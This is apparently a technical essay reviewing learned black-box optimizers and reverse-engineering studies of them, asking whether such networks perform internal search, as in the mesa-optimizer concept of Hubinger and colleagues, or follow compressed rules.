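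One reader replied that a direct optimizer sounds almost exactly like a mesa-optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define it. This is mostly right, since both use an objective to choose between options at the time of use. The main difference is that a direct optimizer can be hand-written, like Spearmint, while a mesa-optimizer has to come from training. Another commenter made a similar connection to Demski's distinction between selection and control.

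Millidge's terms are still useful because they describe the alternative to search and distinguish how a network was trained from how it computes. All the networks discussed here come from amortized training, which fits one function to many problems. Millidge asks in a postscript whether such training tends to produce direct optimizers inside the function, and this question remains open.

Millidge thinks the main constraint is the architecture, because search needs many repeated steps, while a forward pass has a fixed length and little support for branching. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture a direct optimizer needs and that the space of feed-forward networks is very rich. Proofs show that transformers can express search, which supports the commenter, but they don't show that training finds it.

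The same commenter argued that language models imitate goal-directed people so well that they probably do something close to search in the forward pass. Another reader disagreed, saying that training at that scale could produce heuristics that lead to the same behaviour without search. Networks that imitate search programs raise the same issue in a simpler form, because the program they imitate is known exactly.

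### A search program and a table of 121 entries

In a small enough problem, a programmer can amortize a search completely. For example, if the function returns only low, medium or high and the optimizer has five queries, the programmer can run any deterministic search program in advance against every possible sequence of responses and write down each query.

| Query | Responses so far | Entries needed |
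| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 1 | 3 |
| Third | 2 | 9 |
| Fourth | 3 | 27 |
| Fifth | 4 | 81 |
| Total | | 121 |

The entries can omit the earlier queries because a deterministic program always makes the same queries after the same responses. The fifth response needs no entry because no query follows it. If the program uses random numbers, the programmer can fix the random seed first.

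Like the impossibly large table of Spearmint's queries, this table makes the same choices as the program but doesn't search. Even after trying all 81 sequences of four responses, an observer couldn't tell from the queries alone whether the program or the table was running.

A full lookup table is too large to store at 100 queries, the horizon that Chen and colleagues used. Even with three possible responses per query, it would need about $2.6 \times 10^{47}$ entries. With 2,000 possible responses, the fourth query alone needs 8 billion entries, 40 times the number of parameters in the transformer of Meindl and colleagues. A network that performs well over long runs must therefore compress the table.

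This compression could produce a rule. For example, golden-section search would also need an enormous table at 100 queries, but four stored numbers and a short formula can replace it. The compression could also produce a search, since a search program is a short description of its own table.

A network could also combine a learned heuristic with search. One layer might use a learned rule to pick eight promising points and score them in parallel, and the next layer might output the best one. This would be within-step search, but with eight candidates instead of thousands and no repeated loop, so it would fit in a forward pass much more easily than Spearmint's inner search.

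The network also doesn't have to match the search program exactly. Training rewards good queries on common histories, so a learned rule can differ from the search program on rare ones with little effect on the training loss. We therefore can't infer from the need to compress which kind of procedure the network learns. How it was trained provides some further clues.

### Sampling the location of the optimum

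One way to train a map from histories to queries is to give it the right answers. Sutter, Abdulrahman and colleagues (2025), in *Simplifying Bayesian Optimization Via In-Context Direct Optimum Sampling*, do this with a system called FIBO. It approximates Thompson sampling, a method that draws one random function from the surrogate's distribution, finds that function's best point and queries there. Thompson sampling therefore queries each region with the probability that the optimum lies in it, given the history:

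$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x^* \mid D_t).$$

FIBO learns to sample from this distribution directly, without drawing a function or searching for its best point. Sutter and colleagues create each training example in four steps:

1. Draw a random function from a Gaussian process.
2. Find its optimum with a gradient-based search from several starting points.
3. Evaluate the function at random points to make a history.
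4. Keep the history and the optimum, and throw the function away.

The network then learns to give high probability to the true optimum:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_\theta(x^* \mid D)\right].$$

Sutter and colleagues prove that minimizing this loss brings the network's distribution as close as possible, on average, to the correct one. In use, a transformer, initialized with the weights of a surrogate that Müller and colleagues had trained, turns the history into a single list of numbers. A normalizing flow then combines this list with a few random numbers to produce a query. A batch of ten queries needs only ten random draws.

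On a set of chemistry problems, with 200 evaluations in batches of ten, FIBO covered 87% of the distance from the initial value to the best known one. A Gaussian process method covered 89%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. FIBO took 0.14 seconds to propose queries, while the Gaussian process method took 11.6 seconds. On functions from FIBO's own training distribution, the Gaussian process method covered 99% and FIBO covered 93%.

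The search that produced FIBO's training answers could evaluate the true function and its gradient anywhere. The network receives only a list of points and values, so it can't have copied that search. It can learn only where optima tend to be, given a history like the current one.

The network is unlikely to have learned a literal version of the search inside Thompson sampling, in which it would construct a random function internally and find its peak, although this is possible in principle. The flow receives only as many random numbers as the function has inputs (three for a function of three inputs), and specifying a random function normally takes far more. It seems more plausible that the transformer identifies promising regions and the flow spreads its queries over them, though the transformer could still compare regions while doing this. The proof doesn't show which computation the network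 uses, because it is about the distribution of the outputs, and many different computations could produce the same distribution.

A learned map also has to generalize to histories unlike those it was trained on, a weakness that an exact calculation with Bayes' rule wouldn't have. FIBO's training histories consist of points scattered uniformly at random, but late in a real run the queries often cluster around the best point found. The benchmark results suggest that FIBO generalizes to these histories reasonably well.

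### Imitating other optimizers

A network can also be trained to imitate another optimizer's choices. *Evolution Transformer* (Lange, Tian and Tang, 2024) does this with evolution strategies, which keep a bell-shaped distribution over the search space, with a mean $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$ for each input. In each round, or generation, an evolution strategy samples a population of points, evaluates them all on the real function, and shifts the distribution towards the better ones.

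The network receives the points, their values and the current distribution, and outputs a new mean and width. Lange and colleagues train it to match the update made by a teacher algorithm. For each input, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the network's distribution (N) and the teacher's (T):

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{\sigma_T}{\sigma_N} + \frac{\sigma_N^2 + (\mu_N - \mu_T)^2}{2\sigma_T^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

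An error in the mean increases the loss more when the teacher's distribution is narrow. If the student's width matches the teacher's, an error of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss when the width is 1, but 0.5 when the width is 0.1. The student therefore has to predict the mean more precisely to keep the loss low as the teacher approaches a minimum.

The teachers came from four families: finite-difference strategies, which estimate a slope from the population's values; estimation-of-distribution strategies, which refit the distribution to the better points; natural evolution strategies; and simple hill climbing. The network imitated examples of all four. It had only about 300,000 parameters and trained on functions with five inputs, but it also optimized the weights of neural networks that control simulated robots. During training it only predicted the teacher's next update and never ran an optimization,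 so it did not have to work from the results of its own earlier choices until it was used.

These teachers do no within-step search. They evaluate every point they sample on the real function, then update the sampling distribution with a formula. A perfect copy of one of them would do no within-step search either, so successful imitation is no reason to suspect that a network does such a search.

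Lange and colleagues tested a network trained on the natural evolution strategy SNES for three properties:

- **No bias.** When the function returned random values, the mean of the distribution did not drift.
- **Translation invariance.** When they moved the minimum, the network still found it.
- **Adapting its scale.** On a function with a constant slope, where larger steps are better, the width grew quickly.

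These tests confirm that the network responds sensibly to feedback, but they test only its behaviour, which a formula, a table or a search could each produce.

The network's attention patterns provide some internal evidence. Attention was strongest for the points in the population with the best values. On a function whose inputs don't interact, each input's update mostly used information about that input, while on one whose inputs do interact, attention spread across them. These patterns suggest which information the network uses, but not how the network combines it. Lange and colleagues say they "still lack a full mechanistic understanding" of the network. In earlier work with other co-authors, Lange had rewritten a different learned evolution strategy as an explicit formula.

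Lange and colleagues also tried training without a teacher. They made random changes to the network's weights, ran the altered copies on several functions, and trained the network to imitate the best runs. Any procedure the network learns this way is selected for good results instead of copied from a known formula, so there is no teacher to help us predict what the procedure is. The method worked on some tasks but was unstable, and performance on a pendulum-control task improved and then dropped.

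ZeroShotOpt, Meindl and colleagues' system, is a harder case because its teachers do search within each step. The teachers are 12 versions of Bayesian optimization, each pairing one of six acquisition functions with one of two kernels. Running them on 1.6 million synthetic functions took about 150,000 hours of processor time and produced roughly 20 million recorded runs.

The training method is offline reinforcement learning, which learns only from recorded behaviour. Each run has a label giving its length and its final regret, scaled by how well the other methods did on the same function. The transformer learns to predict the next query from the label and the history. In use, the program sets the regret in the label to zero so that the transformer predicts the kind of query that appears in the most successful runs.

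The network scored slightly higher than the best teacher, both on test functions like those in training (an average of 0.647 against 0.629) and on standard benchmarks it had not trained on (0.881 against 0.878). It ranked only eighth on a benchmark of machine learning settings, but a version fine-tuned on similar problems ranked second.

The network could do better than its teachers without doing any search. The labels let it favour whichever teacher's choices worked best after similar histories, so it can combine the strengths of all 12. This explanation is simpler than supposing that the network learned a better search. The hand-written rule that picks one of the network's four proposals could also help.

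A teacher may have scored thousands of candidates before choosing a query, but the recorded runs contain only the chosen queries and their values. Training therefore directly rewards the network only for predicting the teacher's query, not for reproducing the comparison behind it.

Predicting the winner exactly might still require a similar comparison. If an acquisition function has two peaks of nearly equal height, a tiny change in the history can switch the teacher's choice from one to the other. A network that doesn't compare the peaks can assign some probability to each, with a slightly higher loss. The increase is probably small for ZeroShotOpt, because its 12 teachers often disagree and the label doesn't identify which one produced the run, so no network could predict the next query with certainty.

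ZeroShotOpt combines amortized computation with search. The transformer generates each proposal one input at a time, sampling from 2,000 possible ranges. Within each step, the full system searches over four candidates using a hand-written comparison. The transformer proposes candidates good enough that four are sufficient.

OptFormer is an earlier transformer for tuning the settings of machine learning models. It was trained on public benchmarks and a large private database of tuning runs, and it can use the settings' names and descriptions. Meindl and colleagues say that it learned to imitate a variety of algorithms, but that its performance drops significantly on problems unlike those in training.

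### Networks trained on bandit problems

In the systems above, researchers can compare a network only with other imperfect optimizers. Simple bandit problems have a known optimal strategy, so *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) could compare the behaviour and internal state of trained networks with those of an optimal agent.

The bandit problems had two arms and lasted 20 pulls. In the simplest version, each arm gave a reward of 1 with a fixed, unknown probability and 0 otherwise. The networks were LSTMs, trained by reinforcement learning to maximize total reward, discounted by 5% per step. Training did not use the optimal player's choices.

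In principle, the optimal strategy comes from a search over the future. If $s$ is the record of wins and losses on both arms, the value of pulling arm $a$ is

$$Q(a \mid s) = \sum_r p(r \mid s, a)\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(a' \mid s')\right],$$

where $r$ is the reward, $\gamma = 0.95$, and $s'$ is the updated record. The formula refers to itself, so a direct calculation has to follow every possible future to the end. With two arms and two results per pull, there are about a trillion possible 20-pull futures.

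Mikulik and colleagues avoided this calculation even for their optimal player. They used Gittins indices, which give each arm a score based only on its own record. A program calculates the scores in advance, and the player simply pulls the arm with the higher one. An untried arm has an expected payout of 0.5 but an index of about 0.76, so the player prefers it to an arm known to pay 0.7. The index already includes the value of what the player might learn. (Strictly, the indices are optimal when play continues forever, so for 20 pulls they are a close approximation.)

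This is a clear case of compressing a search into a rule. A complete table of responses for 20 pulls would have about a million entries. If both arms start out with the same odds, the rule needs only 210 indices, one for each possible record of up to 19 pulls on a single arm. The indices amortize the search through possible futures, but the player still has to compare the two arms' scores and choose the arm with the higher one.

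The trained networks earned almost exactly as much reward as the optimal player. To compare the internal states, Mikulik and colleagues gave both systems the same sequence of pulls and rewards and trained a separate network to translate one system's memory into the other's. They then checked whether the translated memory was close to the real one and whether it led to equally good choices when they put it into the other system. They call the two systems computationally equivalent if both conditions hold in both directions.

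The translation worked well from the trained networks to the optimal player. In the other direction, the translated memory sometimes led to different outputs, probably because the networks store unnecessary details. When predicting coin flips, for example, the optimal player needs only the numbers of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state. A trained network may store the two sequences differently, and then no translation from the counts can recover which one occurred.

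Even untrained networks often had memories that translated well into the optimal player's record, probably because a large random recurrent network gives almost every history its own distinct state. A good translation is therefore weak evidence that a network learned to keep such a record. The test of outputs is more informative because it requires the translated memory to produce good choices.

These results are good evidence that the networks summarize the past in much the same way as the optimal player. They don't show that the networks search. Although a search defines the optimal strategy, the player in the comparison looks up precomputed scores without exploring possible futures. The test also leaves out the step from memory to choice, where a comparison between arms would happen. A trained network might calculate a score for each arm and compare the scores, or it might have learned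 directly which arm to choose in each memory state.

In *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025) applied the same test to a wider range of problems. They confirmed that ordinary trained networks can behave optimally without the optimal player's compact internal state. They also built a version in which one part of the network learns only to predict observations and rewards, and a separate part uses the resulting summary to choose actions. This version's internal states were consistently closer to the optimal player's than those of the ordinary networks, even when both behaved optimally.

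One of their problems shows how a rule can look like planning. There are 11 arms. One of the first ten pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but its payout is one tenth of the best arm's number, so 0.3 means that arm 3 is best. The optimal strategy is to pull the eleventh arm once, multiply the payout by ten, and pull the arm with that number from then on. Kuo and colleagues found that on hard problems that require this kind of information gathering, only the networks with the predictive part learned the optimal strategy. The strategy is hard to discover during training, but following it takes only one multiplication and no look-ahead.

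## What reverse engineering has found inside learned optimizers

Researchers have reverse engineered two kinds of learned optimizer. One kind uses only function values, and its developers reduced most of what it had learned to a single formula. The other kind receives gradients, so it isn't a black-box optimizer, but researchers have described its internal workings in more detail.

### A learned evolution strategy

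Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, trained a small network to steer an evolution strategy. In each generation, ordinary code draws $N$ points $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from the strategy's bell-shaped distribution, which has a mean $m$ and a width $\sigma$ for each input, and evaluates them. Each point then gets a recombination weight $w_j$, which says how much it counts in the update:

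$$m_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_m)\, m_t + \alpha_m \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j x_j,$$

$$\sigma_{t+1} = (1-\alpha_\sigma)\, \sigma_t + \alpha_\sigma \sqrt{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w_j (x_j - m_t)^2}.$$

The weights add up to 1, and the learning rates $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_\sigma$ control how far the distribution moves. A common hand-written rule divides the weight equally among the best few points and gives the rest zero weight.

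Suppose the function is $(x-2)^2$, the mean is 0, the width is 1, and the four points drawn are −1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 1.5. The best two are 0.9 and 1.5. If each gets half the weight and $\alpha_m = 1$, the mean moves to their average, 1.2. With $\alpha_\sigma = 0.1$, the width grows to 1.02.

Hand-written strategies usually fix the weights and learning rates in advance. In the learned version, a network sets both in every generation. For each point, it receives three numbers: the point's value relative to the rest of the population, its rank, and a flag that is 1 if the point beats the best earlier value. With these numbers as the rows of a matrix $F$, attention computes the weights:

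$$w = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{F W_Q W_K^\top F^\top}{\sqrt{D_K}}\right) F W_V\right).$$

Training determines the matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$, and $D_K$ is 8. The inner softmax sets how much each point's result depends on each of the others, and the outer one makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The order of the points makes no difference.

A separate part of the network sets the learning rates for each input, using the number of generations so far and running averages of how far the search has recently moved along that input. The whole network has fewer than 500 parameters, and in the published code fewer than 70 of them belong to the attention part.

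Lange and colleagues trained it with CMA-ES, a hand-written evolution strategy that doesn't use gradients. In each of 1,500 rounds, CMA-ES generated 256 versions of the network, tested each on 128 problems, and moved towards the better versions. Training took about an hour. The problems came from a small set of standard test functions with 2 to 10 inputs, a randomly shifted minimum and some noise. Each run lasted 50 generations of 16 points, and its score was the best value it found.

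The trained strategy also worked on much larger problems, optimizing the thousands of weights in image classifiers and in networks that control simulated robots. With the smallest of three budgets, it beat the hand-written evolution strategies on five of seven robot tasks, and with the larger budgets it did best on most of them. Strategies trained on a wider range of test functions transferred better.

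Chen and colleagues had to train a separate network for each number of inputs. The learned evolution strategy avoids this because its attention part never receives the points' coordinates, so it treats 16 points the same way whether each has two or 5,000. But this doesn't guarantee good results. In *Task-free Adaptive Meta Black-box Optimization*, Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) retrained the strategy on eight test functions and tried it on 16 others with 500 inputs. Its average result was worse than random search on five of the 16.

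### The rule extracted from the network

Lange and colleagues tested which parts of the network mattered by replacing them with fixed values on the robot tasks. Fixing the learning rates at $\alpha_m = 1$ and $\alpha_\sigma = 0.1$ made little difference. In normal runs, the network changed them early on but soon settled on constant values anyway. Fixing the recombination weights, with equal weight on the better half of the population, made performance worse, so most of what the network had learned was in how it set those weights.

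They then gave the network random values for 256 points and plotted each point's weight against its rank. A short formula fitted the curve well. If $r_j$ is the rank, scaled to run from −0.5 for the best point to 0.5 for the worst, the formula is

$$w_j = \frac{\exp(-20\, s(\beta r_j))}{\sum_k \exp(-20\, s(\beta r_k))}, \qquad s(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad \beta \approx 12.5.$$

For a population of 16, this gives the weights below.

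| Rank | Extracted rule | Equal weight on the better half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 24% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 17% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 3% | 12.5% |
| 7 and 8 | Under 1% together | 12.5% each |
| 9 to 16 | Almost nothing | 0% |

The learned rule is pickier than the fixed one, but it still averages over several good points instead of jumping to the best.

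Lange and colleagues built a new evolution strategy from this formula, with the learning rates fixed at the values above. It performed about as well as the network on the robot tasks, and tuning $\beta$ improved it further.

The formula only approximates the network. It uses ranks alone, while the network also receives the relative values and the flag for a new best point. On one walking task, the network sometimes put most of the weight on the best point and sometimes spread it over several, whereas the formula's weight for each rank stays the same across generations. Varying the weights seems to matter little on the robot tasks, since the formula does about as well without it.

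### What the design had already ruled out

This system searches in the query loop, the code outside the network that draws and evaluates points, and much of the optimizing happens there. The system does not score points before evaluating them.

Training could not have produced a search over untried points, because the network never receives coordinates and so can't build a surrogate model of the function. If two functions return the same 16 values in the same order, the attention part gives the best point the same weight on both, even if that point is at 1.5 on one function and at −40 on the other. A surrogate would have to distinguish the two locations.

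The part that sets the learning rates has a little more information, because its running averages roughly indicate the direction in which values have been improving. But it doesn't receive positions either, and it outputs only two learning rates per input.

So the extracted rule isn't evidence that training prefers rules to internal search, because the architecture allowed only rules. It does show that a simple rule can optimize well, even well enough to train optimizers. Lange and colleagues started with a version of the network that had random weights, used it to search for better weights for itself, and switched to the new weights whenever they were better. The final version also worked on the robot tasks.

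*Discovering Attention-Based Genetic Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (Lange, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar method to learn the selection and mutation steps of a genetic algorithm, with fewer than 1,500 parameters. It describes the resulting mechanisms as still partially opaque.

### Recurrent optimizers that receive gradients

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, studied recurrent networks similar to the 2016 network of Andrychowicz and colleagues. These networks are related to black-box optimizers but differ in receiving the function's gradient at every step. The gradient gives the downhill direction, which a black-box optimizer has to work out from the function's values at different points.

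The network runs separately on each parameter of the problem. For a parameter $x$ with gradient $g$, step $k$ is

$$h^{k+1} = F(h^k, g^k), \qquad x^{k+1} = x^k + w^\top h^{k+1},$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $F$ is the network's update, and $w$ is a fixed list of weights that turns the hidden state into a change in $x$.

The researchers trained optimizers for four tasks:

- random linear regression problems;
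- the Rosenbrock function, which has two inputs and a curved valley;
- training a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points;
- training a network with 82,250 parameters to recognize handwritten digits.

The training loss was the average value over a run. By this measure, the learned optimizers beat three standard methods (momentum, RMSProp and Adam) on every task, even though the researchers had tuned each of the three by trying 2,500 random settings.

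One of their tools for looking inside is the *update function*. It gives the step the optimizer would take for each possible gradient if its hidden state were $h$:

$$\Delta x(g) = w^\top F(h, g).$$

Well-known methods have recognizable update functions. For plain gradient descent, the function is a straight line whose slope is the learning rate. Gradient clipping limits the effect of very large gradients, so the line flattens at both ends. Momentum keeps the search moving in its recent direction, which shifts the line up or down. RMSProp lowers the learning rate after large gradients, which makes the line less steep.

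The update function describes the optimizer at one moment. To study how the hidden state changes over time, the researchers looked for *fixed points*, which are hidden states that stay the same as long as the gradient does. For a constant gradient $g^*$, a fixed point $h^*$ satisfies $h^* = F(h^*, g^*)$. Close to a fixed point, even a complicated network behaves almost like a linear one. With $g^* = 0$, this *linearization* is

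$$F(h, g) \approx h^* + J(h - h^*) + b\,g,$$

where $J$ and $b$ describe how strongly $F$ responds to small changes in the hidden state and the gradient. A linear system can generally be split into independent parts, called modes. Each one follows the equation

$$v_j^{k+1} = \beta_j v_j^k + \alpha_j g^k + \text{constant},$$

which is the update rule for momentum, apart from the constant. The numbers $\beta_j$ are the eigenvalues of $J$, and they determine how long each mode remembers past gradients. If $\beta_j$ is 0.9, for example, about 35% of a gradient's effect on the mode is left after ten steps.

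On three of the four tasks, the hidden state settled at a single fixed point, where one or two modes accounted for most of the optimizer's behavior. The clearest case was an optimizer partway through training on linear regression, which had one dominant mode. That mode's learning rate and momentum matched the best settings for ordinary momentum. When the researchers ran the mode alone, it behaved almost exactly like the whole optimizer. With more training, the optimizer began to outperform momentum, so it must have learned something else.

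The optimizers also clipped large gradients to a degree that suited the task. Linear regression needed hardly any clipping, while the Rosenbrock function, which sometimes produces very large gradients, needed more. The digit optimizer took smaller steps for very large gradients than for moderately large ones, and the researchers could not explain why.

On the linear regression and digits tasks, the optimizers' hidden states kept changing even when the gradient was zero. These changes didn't move the parameters, but they raised the learning rate and later lowered it. The optimizers learned this schedule in training, whereas engineers often program one by hand.

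The optimizers also adapted their learning rates to the gradients. When the researchers held the gradient at different nonzero values, the fixed points on three tasks formed an S-shaped curve. The fixed points for the largest gradients were at the two ends, where the update function was less steep. A series of large gradients therefore pulls the hidden state towards one end of the curve and lowers the learning rate. RMSProp has a similar effect, but it uses a running average of squared gradients.

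In the digit optimizer, the learning rate also differed between layers and parameter types. Maheswaranathan and colleagues stress that this finding is a correlation, since the optimizer may have been responding to something else that varies with the layer. They also say they lack a "holistic picture" of how the mechanisms work together.

None of these mechanisms compares possible steps. The optimizer that matched momentum relied almost entirely on a single running total. This matters for the 2019 definition because Hubinger and colleagues cited the 2016 network as evidence that a recurrent network can learn to optimize internally, but similar networks rely largely on rules for converting gradients into steps. They also don't need to represent an objective, because the loss is computed outside the network, which receives only the gradient. Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as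 an optimizer, but it includes the loss it reduces, while these networks supply only the rule for each step.

### Do other learned optimizers work this way?

Both studies found rules that perform well, and neither found an internal search. This is some evidence that learned optimizers are just collections of heuristics, but the networks they examined differ from most learned black-box optimizers in ways that make search less likely.

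The attention part of the learned evolution strategy has fewer than 70 parameters, while the transformer of Meindl and colleagues has 200 million. A network with 70 parameters can encode little more than a short rule.

The architectures also limit what the optimizers can compute. Like the learned evolution strategy, the recurrent optimizers never receive a point's position. They handle each parameter separately, so they can't compare two points in the full space. Such an optimizer could track its own steps and estimate how sharply the function curves along one parameter, but this would most naturally lead to a formula for the next step.

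Reverse-engineering methods are best at finding mechanisms researchers already know. An update function is informative largely because people recognize the shapes of familiar methods in it. Linearization describes almost any smooth recurrent network as a set of momentum-like modes near a fixed point, even if momentum describes the network's behaviour poorly elsewhere. If a network compared two candidate points, its output might jump when their ranking changed, and a linear approximation around a single fixed point could easily miss that jump.

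Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, make a related limitation precise. They study transformers that act, receive feedback and act again with their weights frozen. To work out what such a network has learned, they compare its choices with those of several known algorithms. Ordinary runs may never reach the situations where these algorithms disagree, so they search for such histories before testing the network. The distance between two policies $\pi$ and $\mu$ is

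$$d(\pi, \mu) = \sum_i c_i\, \mathrm{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid h_i),\, \mu(\cdot \mid h_i)\big),$$

where $h_i$ is a history, the $c_i$ are weights that add up to 1, and TV (total variation) measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0 to 1. Suppose the network is within 0.1 of one algorithm, and every pair of algorithms on the list is more than 0.2 apart. Then that algorithm is the only closest match.

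The method always picks something from the list, even if the network does something that isn't on it. It also compares only choices, so Wu and colleagues say that it "does not identify a unique internal algorithm". The evidence for the extracted rule and for momentum is stronger, because in both cases the researchers also looked inside the network and removed or isolated parts of it.

### Optimizers that read the points they query

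The best place to look for internal search would be a network that receives raw query points and keeps its weights frozen, like those of Chen and colleagues, because it could at least contain a surrogate model of the function it is optimizing. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a reverse-engineering study of such a network. The Evolution Transformer of Lange and colleagues receives points, but the only evidence about its internals is its attention patterns.

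The optimizer that Wang and colleagues built nearly qualifies. It uses attention over both the positions and the values of a population to combine existing points into new ones, but its weights also change during the run. After each generation, gradient descent adjusts the weights to bring the new points $\hat P$ closer to $E$, the best points found so far, by reducing $\|\hat P - E\|^2$. Without this adjustment, the optimizer did significantly worse on 14 of 16 test functions.

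Wang and colleagues plotted the attention weights at different stages of a run. The new points came mostly from a small group of good points, which did not always include the best one. These plots indicate which points the network combines, but not whether it estimates how good a new point will be before proposing it.

Geminiani and Klein studied how their candidate-ranking transformer explores by analyzing its queries rather than its internal computations. They fitted a Gaussian process and measured how much weight the queries gave to uncertainty compared with predicted value. The weight on uncertainty started high and fell steadily as observations accumulated, much as it does for some hand-written methods. The version they tested receives no uncertainty estimate, so it might compute one internally or follow a simpler rule, such as avoiding points already tried while the history is short.

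This transformer is designed to score each candidate using only the history and that candidate, so it can't compare candidates until it has scored them.

Researchers know more about networks that read raw points and only make predictions. These include prior-data fitted networks, which Müller and colleagues used as surrogates. *Mechanistic Evidence for Spectral Structures in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Sharma, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether seven such networks represent a function's frequency, or how quickly it oscillates. Frequency plays a role similar to that of the length scale in a Gaussian process.

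They trained a linear probe to predict the frequency from a weighted sum of the network's activations. Its $R^2$ was at least 0.95 in all seven networks, where 1 is perfect. As a control, they also tested one of the networks before training. The linear probe's score fell to 0.18, but a more powerful, nonlinear probe still scored at least 0.99. The nonlinear probe's success is therefore not evidence of anything the network learned in training.

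Sharma and colleagues therefore tested whether the networks use the frequency. They copied part of a network's internal activity from one dataset to another and measured how far its prediction for the second dataset moved towards its prediction for the first. In a network trained only on functions made from decision trees, they copied the 16 of 192 directions of activity most closely related to frequency. The effect was 68% of a full transfer, compared with 6% for 16 random directions.

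Other quantities may be harder to find. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes probes for a function's coefficients in TabPFN, a widely used network of this kind. The probes worked well within a single fit but failed on other fits, which suggests that the network doesn't store the coefficients in one fixed way. If the way a learned optimizer stored its scores for possible queries also varied between functions, a probe trained on one function could fail on the next even though the scores were there.

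Sharma and colleagues' results make it plausible that an optimizer reading raw points would also infer how quickly the function varies. It could use that estimate to predict and compare values at many untried points, or put it directly into a formula for the size of its next step. The networks in the study do neither, because they were not trained to choose queries.

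## Whether training on unseen functions favours internal search

Expectations about networks that read raw points and choose queries rest on arguments about what training favours, because there are no reverse-engineering studies of such networks. The best-known argument comes from a toy model in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which concludes that the more varied the tasks are, the more training favours a model that searches at run time. Learned black-box optimizers look like an ideal case for this argument, since every function they optimize is new to them.

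### A budget of bits

The model measures optimization in bits. One bit halves the set of remaining options, so picking the best of 1,024 random candidates supplies about ten bits. Hubinger and colleagues assume that reaching a given level of performance always takes some minimum number of bits. Training can supply them by tuning the network's responses in advance, or the network can supply them at run time by searching for a good action. The model has four quantities:

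- $P$ is the number of bits that training can supply, which should grow roughly with the number of training steps.
- $N$ is the number of task instances, each of which needs a completely distinct policy.
- $x$ is the number of bits the network supplies at run time on each instance.
- $f(x)$ is the number of training bits it takes to produce a network that can do this.

The training bits left over, $P - f(x)$, go into tuning and have to be divided among all $N$ instances. The run-time bits go entirely to the instance at hand. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training selects the $x$ that gives each instance the largest total:

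$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x.$$

Suppose $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = 2x^2$. The total stops rising when $4x/N = 1$, so the best $x$ is $N/4$. But $f(x)$ can't exceed $P$, so $x$ can be at most $\sqrt{500} \approx 22.4$.

| Instances ($N$) | Best $x$ | Tuning per instance | Total per instance | Total without search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 249.5 | 250.5 | 250 |
| 40 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
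| 400 | 22.4 (the limit) | 0 | 22.4 | 2.5 |

With four instances, training can tune the network to each one so thoroughly that search adds almost nothing. With 40, search supplies a third of the total. From about 90 instances on, it is best to spend the whole training budget on learning to search. The exact numbers depend on an invented cost function, but the trend toward search doesn't, because adding instances leaves less tuning for each one without changing the number of bits that search supplies at run time.

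Chen and colleagues trained their networks on an unlimited supply of random functions. If each function is an instance, $N$ is practically infinite, and the model predicts that the network will do as much run-time optimization as it can.

### Do different functions need different policies?

That prediction depends on every function needing its own policy, which is doubtful here. A black-box optimizer's policy is a map from histories to queries. Two functions drawn from the same Gaussian process have different minima, but one map can handle both because the functions return different values, which lead to different queries. Golden-section search, for example, uses one rule for every function with a single valley.

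*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019), a theoretical account of training networks with memory on many tasks, says that such training turns the hard problem of probabilistic inference into curve fitting. The trained strategy amortizes the updates that Bayes' rule would require, and its memory stores the information gained from the history so far. Mikulik and colleagues add that agents that behave optimally across the whole range of tasks are fixed points of this training. Once a network behaves that way, the loss does not push it to switch between learned rules and internal search.

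If the functions require $M$ distinct policies, the tuning should be divided by $M$ instead of $N$. With one shared map, $M = 1$ and the best $x$ in the example is a quarter of a bit, less than a single comparison between two random candidates.

The argument can be rescued by treating each history as an instance. Hubinger and colleagues admit that $N$ is vague, because one can divide an environment into instances at several levels. Histories make more sense as instances for within-step search, since at each step the network chooses one query for one history. Histories almost never repeat after the first query, so $N$ is again enormous.

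Similar histories usually require similar next queries, so a smooth map from history to query can handle them. Such a map breaks down where a small change in the observed values should move the next query to a different valley. These switches are probably rare for smooth functions of one variable, but could be common for bumpy functions of six variables with several valleys of similar depth. Comparing candidate queries would therefore be more useful to a network trained on the bumpy functions.

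Even where the premise holds, the model favours optimization at run time, not necessarily search within a step. A chess player can't take a move back, so they have to compare moves before making one. A black-box optimizer can query points and compare the results, so the query loop itself supplies bits of optimization at run time. In golden-section search, each comparison reduces the interval to 61.8% of its length, a gain of about 0.7 bits. Ten queries allow nine comparisons, which supply about six bits on a function the method has never seen. Training on diverse functions therefore strongly favours networks that respond to the values they receive, but a network can do this with a fixed rule.

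The model also assumes that learning to search is equally hard however varied the tasks are. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks the same in every environment, though they accept that the difficulty isn't completely independent of diversity. For a black-box optimizer, only part of the search is general. The step that finds the highest score can be the same for all functions, but the scores depend on an estimate of how these particular functions behave. More varied functions make that estimate harder to learn, so $f(x)$ should rise with diversity too.

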